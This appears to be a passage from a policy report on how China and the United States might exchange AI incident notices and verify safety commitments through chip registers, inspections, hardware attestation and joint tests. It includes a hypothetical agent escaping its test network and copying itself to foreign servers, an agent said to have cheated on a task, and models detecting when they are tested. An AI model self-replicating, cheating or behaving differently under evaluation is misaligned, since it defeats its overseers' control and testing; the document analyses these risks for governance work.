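Zeng's group offers the most detailed outline so far of how countries might exchange reports. It proposes common fields for what happened, which systems were involved, and the type and severity of the harm. These fields build on a reporting framework that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published in 2025. Countries would also report near misses, agree which information stays confidential, and name specialist contacts for cross-border cases. They would set criteria for escalating a case and deadlines for responding to it, and hold joint rehearsals. The rehearsals would follow the model of a World Health Organization exercise from April 2026 that tested how countries would handle a disease outbreak.

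The proposal sets no deadlines or thresholds, so governments would still have to negotiate these difficult parts. It also leaves out military AI, where a misunderstanding could do the most damage.

The same group checked public information on 24 countries, including China and the United States but not Russia. About a quarter had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and fewer than 30 per cent had them for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises. More than half took part in international standards work and similar bodies, which seems to be easier for governments than telling each other about AI incidents.

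The writers do not represent any government, but the conference's organiser is China's internet regulator, so Beijing presumably finds the idea tolerable. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect and a listed contributor, made a similar case in a Chinese newspaper interview, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (Zhang, 2026). He wants China and the United States to begin with detecting and responding to incidents, much as France and Germany began with coal and steel after the Second World War. A small success would build trust for harder subjects. He concedes that countries do not yet agree on how to recognise an incident.

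### A sample notice

Suppose an agent being tested by an American company leaves the test network and copies itself to rented servers in Guangzhou. Washington sends Beijing the notice below. The last two columns show what Washington would be tempted to leave out, and what Beijing would if the agent were Chinese and had spread to Virginia.

| Field | Sample entry | Washington might withhold | Beijing might withhold |
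|---|---|---|---|
| Time and urgency | 3 March, 06:20 UTC. Serious and still spreading | Nothing | Nothing, but approval may take hours |
| What happened | An AI agent left a company's test network and copied itself to servers in Guangzhou | Little | Any effect on politics or public order |
| System involved | Developer, model and version | The name of an unreleased model, to protect the company | The developer's name, if it works for the armed forces |
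| Machines affected | A list of server addresses | Addresses it knows only through spying | Government networks and critical infrastructure, to hide weak points |
| How it got in | Through a software flaw, which the maker is fixing | Details of the flaw, which Chinese hackers could use | Details of the flaw, for the same reason and because of the 2021 regulation |
| How to stop it | Disconnect these servers and cancel these access keys | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
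| Harm so far | Two firms have lost files. No known injuries | The victims' names | The victims' names, and the scale if it is embarrassing |
| Who ordered it | Nobody ordered an attack | The agent's full logs, which show how the company trains and tests | The same logs, and any state role in the test |
| Next update | Within six hours, from a named duty officer | Nothing | Nothing |

Neither state has much reason to hide the time of an incident, the remedy or the next update. Along with a list of the affected machines in the recipient's own country, these details are most of what engineers in Guangzhou would need. A notice that left out the flaw would teach them little about the failure, but it would still work as a warning. Reassuring the other state that nobody ordered an attack would be harder, because the logs that might support that claim are also what both states most want to keep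 secret.

The description should stick to what the agent did, because two governments could argue for days about whether an agent was "rogue" while it continued to copy itself. Headlines used that word for the agent in the Hugging Face case, but Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, disagreed. He said the agent had been given a task and had cheated to complete it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*).

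If the servers were in Novosibirsk, Washington could try the Russian contact in the UN directory. It would do better to keep the nuclear centres for cases that might look like an attack on early-warning or command systems, because any message sent through them could cause alarm, even one about a company's stray software.

### Would the notices do harm?

A notice of an AI incident can reveal weaknesses, so the best answer is to split it in two. The first message contains only what the other side needs to protect itself, while the details of the flaw go privately to the software's maker to fix. The second message, sent once the fix is available, gives the technical lesson. A rival would still learn that a laboratory had lost control of an agent, but it might well find that out anyway when the agent turned up on its servers.

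Notices could also be used as propaganda. A Chinese newspaper could print one as proof that American AI is out of control, and an American senator could use a Chinese notice the same way. Governments can agree to keep notices confidential for a fixed period and to state, as the EU's code of practice does, that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Regularly reporting near misses would also help, because routine notices are less newsworthy. But secrecy can leave victims unprotected, so anyone should be free to publish the advice on stopping the agent immediately. Leaks can't be ruled out, and the main risk for a government that leaks a notice would be that it doesn't receive the next one.

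The most serious objection to incident notices is that they could be false. A sender might be mistaken, might be trying to trick the recipient into disconnecting its own servers, or might be passing off spying as an accident. The recipient can guard against the first two by checking the machines listed in the notice before acting, so a notice should never trigger an automatic response.

Spying is harder to rule out. As a partial safeguard, the company can run its logs through a standard mathematical function that produces a short code, and include the code in the notice. If the company later opens the logs to an investigator, the investigator can run the same function. A matching code shows that nobody has changed the logs since the notice went out, but not that they were accurate to begin with, which is much harder to check. A reassuring notice therefore probably won't settle who was responsible,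 but it can give leaders a reason to investigate before they retaliate, which may be enough.

These arrangements help only if someone answers the messages. Messages should be written in both languages and go to an office with standing permission to acknowledge them. If the office doesn't acknowledge a message within an hour, the sender should contact a more senior official whom both sides have named in advance. China and the United States could test this by sending each other an unannounced test notice about an imaginary agent on a Sunday night.

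## Could they check each other's AI safety promises?

They could check some of these promises. Governments can already compare a company's published safety policy with its conduct, and run the same tests on the same model. They could probably also find most very large undeclared data centres, so they could partly check a limit on the biggest training runs. But the tools for checking a rival's model without seeing it are still experimental, and a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons is almost impossible to check from outside.

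### What would a breach look like?

A promise is easiest to check when breaking it leaves evidence that is hard to hide. "Compute" in the table means the amount of calculation used to train a model.

| Promise | What would show a breach | Can outsiders check it in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety policies | No policy appears, or a company releases a model without doing what its policy requires | Yes for publication, partly for practice |
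| Run agreed tests | Results are missing, or another tester cannot reproduce them | Yes, if the tester can use the model |
| Limit training compute | An undeclared data centre, missing chips, or signs of training on chips declared for other work | Partly, and mainly at large sites |
| Keep humans in nuclear decisions | Launch software that can act without an order, or an insider's account of it | Hardly at all |

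An inspector could watch two officers turn their launch keys without learning whether they were simply following an AI system's advice, and no nuclear power would show a rival its launch software. Xi and Biden's 2024 commitment to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons therefore depends mostly on each country's self-interest.

The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report proposes three levels of verification: reviewing commitments, checking how models behave, and technical verification. The third level includes hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what it ran, but the report proposes only to "explore" this. The plan sets no compute limit and doesn't cover military AI, so it addresses only the first two of the four promises in the table.

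### Documents and joint tests

Document review needs no new technology. For each promise in a company's policy, a reviewer looks for the test report, release note or incident record that should exist if the company kept that promise. The Conference suggests a standard record of who assessed a model, what they tested, which risks remain and when the next review is due. More than 40 per cent of the 24 countries it examined had fairly stable arrangements for such disclosure, and a similar share had them for independent review. But a company can write consistent documents about safeguards it never installed. The Conference accepts that outsiders cannot easily tell from company statements alone whether the safeguards exist.

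Tests give better evidence. A joint test could work like this:

1. Both sides choose a behaviour, such as an agent leaving its test environment, and agree on the tasks, the tools the agent may use and what counts as a failure.
2. Each side tests the same model separately, with some tasks that the developer has not seen.
3. They compare results and repeat the tests where they disagree.
4. They test again after a major update or after the developer has fixed a fault.

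The tests have to separate what a model can do from what it will do with its safeguards on. Otherwise, two laboratories can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The Conference wants countries to exchange methods first and only later accept each other's results.

Friendly governments already test frontier models together, and the World Internet Conference's 2025 report mentions such tests within the American-led network of AI safety institutes. China and the United States have no known joint testing programme, but American officials can test many Chinese models without asking, because the developers publish the weights. Chinese officials can't do the same with the leading American models, as their unsuccessful request for Mythos showed. Joint testing would therefore give China more new information than it would give the United States, which makes it useful for Washington to offer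 in a negotiation.

Even a well-run test has gaps. A developer may be using a stronger model internally than the one it submits for testing. Models can also detect when they are being tested, as China's own AI Safety Governance Framework warns.

### Counting chips and visiting data centres

Nobody can count a rival's calculations from a distance, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need a building, electricity and cooling. Proposals for compute limits therefore start with the chips.

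The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believes that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. For MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would halt the most advanced AI development, possibly for decades. The United States and China would run it at first. Its system for controlling chips works roughly as follows:

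1. Within 120 days, each country moves every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities. It registers the type, number, location and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips.
2. Inspectors visit the facilities and check the chips against the register.
3. Inspectors also follow new chips from the factory until somebody installs them in a declared facility.
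4. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared sites, using satellites, electricity data and informants. Inspectors can then visit a suspicious site at short notice.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates physical inspection as usable now, although it takes a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. Remote video walkthroughs, in which an auditor directs the camera, can help. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls them "relatively established" and suggests trying such methods on exported chips before relying on them in an AI treaty.

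Tracking new chips is also feasible, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors and only three firms make the high-speed memory they need. China's growing domestic chip industry makes this harder, since inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

Existing chips are the bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

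American export controls also give China a reason not to declare all its chips. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese documents, which found over $3 billion in planned and completed projects tied to restricted Nvidia processors. A complete Chinese register of chips would show Washington where its controls had failed and perhaps whom to prosecute. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips already in the country, or the initial count would be wrong.

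A chip's location also doesn't show who controls it. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified at least two Chinese-owned Nvidia customers in California. This would matter less under MIRI's draft, because inspectors would check what the chips were doing in either country.

### How long would a forbidden run take?

The time a training run needs depends on the size of the run, the number of chips, their speed, and their utilisation, which is the share of their theoretical speed they reach in practice:

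time = compute limit ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 of them do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they would reach 10²⁴ operations in 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days.

MIRI's draft sets three limits on training. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or give an existing model more than 10²³ operations of further training. Any run above 10²² operations needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The table shows the formula's result for each limit, assuming the same speed and utilisation, and how hard the site would be to find.

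| H100 chips | 10²² | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | The draft does not require monitoring |
| 100 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | Very hard, because it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days | Hard, because its cooling looks like a hotel's or hospital's |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 2.9 days | Mostly possible by satellite, unless somebody hides it |
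| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours | Difficult to hide, but not certain to be found |

The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten, who put the turning point at about 10,000 H100s. That many chips draw 10 megawatts and need unusually large cooling equipment for the size of the building. In the satellite study they rely on, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample is small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But deliberate concealment makes detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

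At a declared site with 10,000 chips, the operator could break the main limit over a long weekend. Monthly visits would not guard against this, so MIRI's draft requires continuous monitoring. At an undeclared site, 1,000 chips could break the limit in a month, and inspectors would probably not spot the building in satellite images. Their best chance is to find the chips before the training run begins, because the run is too short to give them much time to detect it.

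The draft leaves a gap for the smallest clusters. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming faster, less precise arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation. On the same assumptions, they would reach the 10²³ FLOP limit on further training in about 73 days. Somebody could download an open-weight model and illegally retrain it in under three months, on a cluster that cost about $500,000 in 2025, without being inspected.

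*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a country could also cheat by doing forbidden research on a small secret cluster, then using the results in a larger run on monitored machines. Inspectors at the large site would have to recognise the new method in the training code. MIRI's draft tries to deal with this by allowing only techniques on an approved list.

A higher limit would be easier to check. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that ban training only above 10²⁷ operations. A run of that size would take 10,000 H100s almost eight years and 100,000 H100s more than nine months, so inspectors could concentrate on enormous sites. But the higher limit would permit models trained with a thousand times more compute than MIRI's draft allows. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, but its inspectors would struggle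 to enforce that limit.

Any fixed compute limit also becomes less effective as developers find better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, which 16 H100s could do in about three weeks. These improvements are MIRI's main reason for restricting AI research as well as training, although a government would find it even harder to check what a rival's researchers were working on.

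### Can a chip prove what it ran?

Hardware attestation would let inspectors monitor a data centre without reading everything in it:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that nobody has altered its basic software.
3. During training, it regularly calculates a "fingerprint" of the model, a short code that changes if the model changes.
4. It signs these fingerprints with its key, so that nobody can forge them later.
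5. Inspectors choose some stretches of the run, have them repeated on a machine both sides trust, and check that the fingerprints match.

The H100 has a built-in key, checks its software and can sign a report about its own state. But Ansari notes that its protected mode did not yet cover work spread across several chips, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. More research is needed before anyone can prove what happened in a whole training run. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop chips that can meter their own use, and another four years to get enough of them into service. If serious work began now, enough would be in service by the early 2030s.

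Inspectors could instead put instruments outside the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tries to check an operator's claims from the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip draws. Its recordings include training hidden inside work declared as serving users. This is a laboratory study of one chip, not a test in a data centre whose owner is trying to cheat. Other researchers have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from power, network and chip-activity data, but Ansari found no systematic test against operators who disguised their work.

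A related method would let a tester learn a model's score without getting the model:

1. The developer and the foreign tester agree on a test program, and both read its code.
2. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the tester the encrypted questions, to a "secure enclave", a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot look into.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the score and the model's fingerprint.
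4. The tester later checks that the developer has released the same model.

This would suit rivals well, since the developer can keep its model secret and the tester can keep its questions secret. It needs more research, though. Researchers have repeatedly broken into Intel's enclaves, and a state intelligence agency would try harder. Deceptive models would also be harder to catch, because a tester who sees only a score can't read the model's reasoning for signs that it recognised the test.

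### Nvidia and the foreign off switch

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the CAC, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip sold in China. Xinhua's official account, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), says the company had to explain the chip's security risks and provide evidence. According to the CAC's statement, quoted by TRT World (2025), American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. The statement also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature, but neither claim shows that the H20 had a back door.

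Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors (Fortune, 2025), and added in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that they should not have them either. But in August, Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chips, especially for government and security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

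Beijing may have feared a back door, wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, or both. By January 2026 China was letting three of its largest technology companies buy the more powerful H200, according to a Washington Examiner photo caption citing Reuters. The CAC's suspicion evidently did not outweigh the need for chips.

The dispute is a bad sign for attestation because MIRI's draft relies on some of the functions that alarmed the CAC. Inspectors could use chips that report on themselves, and the treaty's council could switch chips off remotely if it could not verify compliance. China would have a seat and a veto on that council, a large improvement on a switch controlled by Washington. But Chinese officials would still have to trust that an American company had not built another switch into the chips. Ansari considers the sovereignty objection to remote shutdown more serious than the technical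 one.

The United States may make shared verification harder by acting alone. The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced chips to verify the chips' location. In July 2026 the Senate was expected to add it to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. To check a chip's location, a server sends it a challenge and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) supports the bill and notes that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. The same check could support a treaty, but Chinese officials will be slower to accept it as neutral if they first encounter it as a tool of export enforcement.

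Russia has the same fear but less choice, since most of its AI hardware is foreign. The 2009 information-security treaty it signed with China and others lists hidden functions in exported equipment as a threat. A compute limit as low as MIRI's would also have to include Russia. If the 1,111 Dell servers that reportedly reached it from India in 2024 each held eight chips as fast as an H100, together they could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over three days, though they probably went to many different buyers.

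Military sites are even harder to check. MIRI's draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities and use more automated monitoring there. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a partial precedent. It let inspectors stand at the gates of certain missile factories, without going inside, and weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. But a person can carry a trained model out of a building on a disk in their pocket. Electricity meters at the fence would show that many chips were busy, but not whether they were training a model or simulating a nuclear explosion, and armies would not want to disclose which.

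Countries have sometimes allowed foreign inspections despite concerns about sovereignty. Russia and China agreed in 1997 to let each other inspect forces near their common border. American and Russian officers inspected each other's nuclear bases for decades, until the visits stopped during the pandemic in 2020. The visits had not resumed when Putin suspended Russia's part in the New START treaty in 2023, so even a working inspection system can fail when relations worsen.

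### The joint nuclear experiment of 1988

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite this treaty as a precedent for a numerical limit on AI training, but it also led to a dispute over measurement. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves, which the rock at the main Soviet test site carried better than the rock in Nevada. Some Soviet tests therefore looked larger than they were, Washington accused Moscow of probable violations, and the treaty remained unratified for 16 years.

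The two governments dealt with this in the Joint Verification Experiment. On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Each side used its own instruments, and they could compare results. The Americans preferred to use a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and how fast it shortened gave the size of the explosion. In 1990 the countries agreed on new rules for measurement and inspection, and the treaty finally came into force.

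China and the United States could try something similar with AI. Each would set up a small test cluster and let the other attach its own power meters and network monitors. The operators would run a mix of permitted work and hidden training, and both sides would see what the instruments detected. Nobody would need to bring a secret model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines one suitable instrument, a device that records a cluster's network traffic for later checking. To guard against spying, the visitors could use an old arms-control technique and bring two identical instruments. The hosts would choose one for the test and take the other apart.

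The comparison with nuclear testing has limits. Seismometers can detect a large underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away, while a training run may leave no sign outside the building except its electricity use. The superpowers also had only a few test sites to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100 chips.

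The nuclear limit was also stable, since 150 kilotons did as much damage in 1990 as in 1974, whereas better training methods mean that 10²⁴ operations produce a more dangerous model every year. In 1988 both governments owned their bomb programmes and could order their scientists to cooperate. To verify an AI limit, the American government would have to persuade or compel private companies to let Chinese instruments into their buildings.

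A joint experiment could show whether the instruments work on machines both sides know about. It would do little to help find a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, so verifying a limit as low as MIRI's would still depend heavily on spies and informants.
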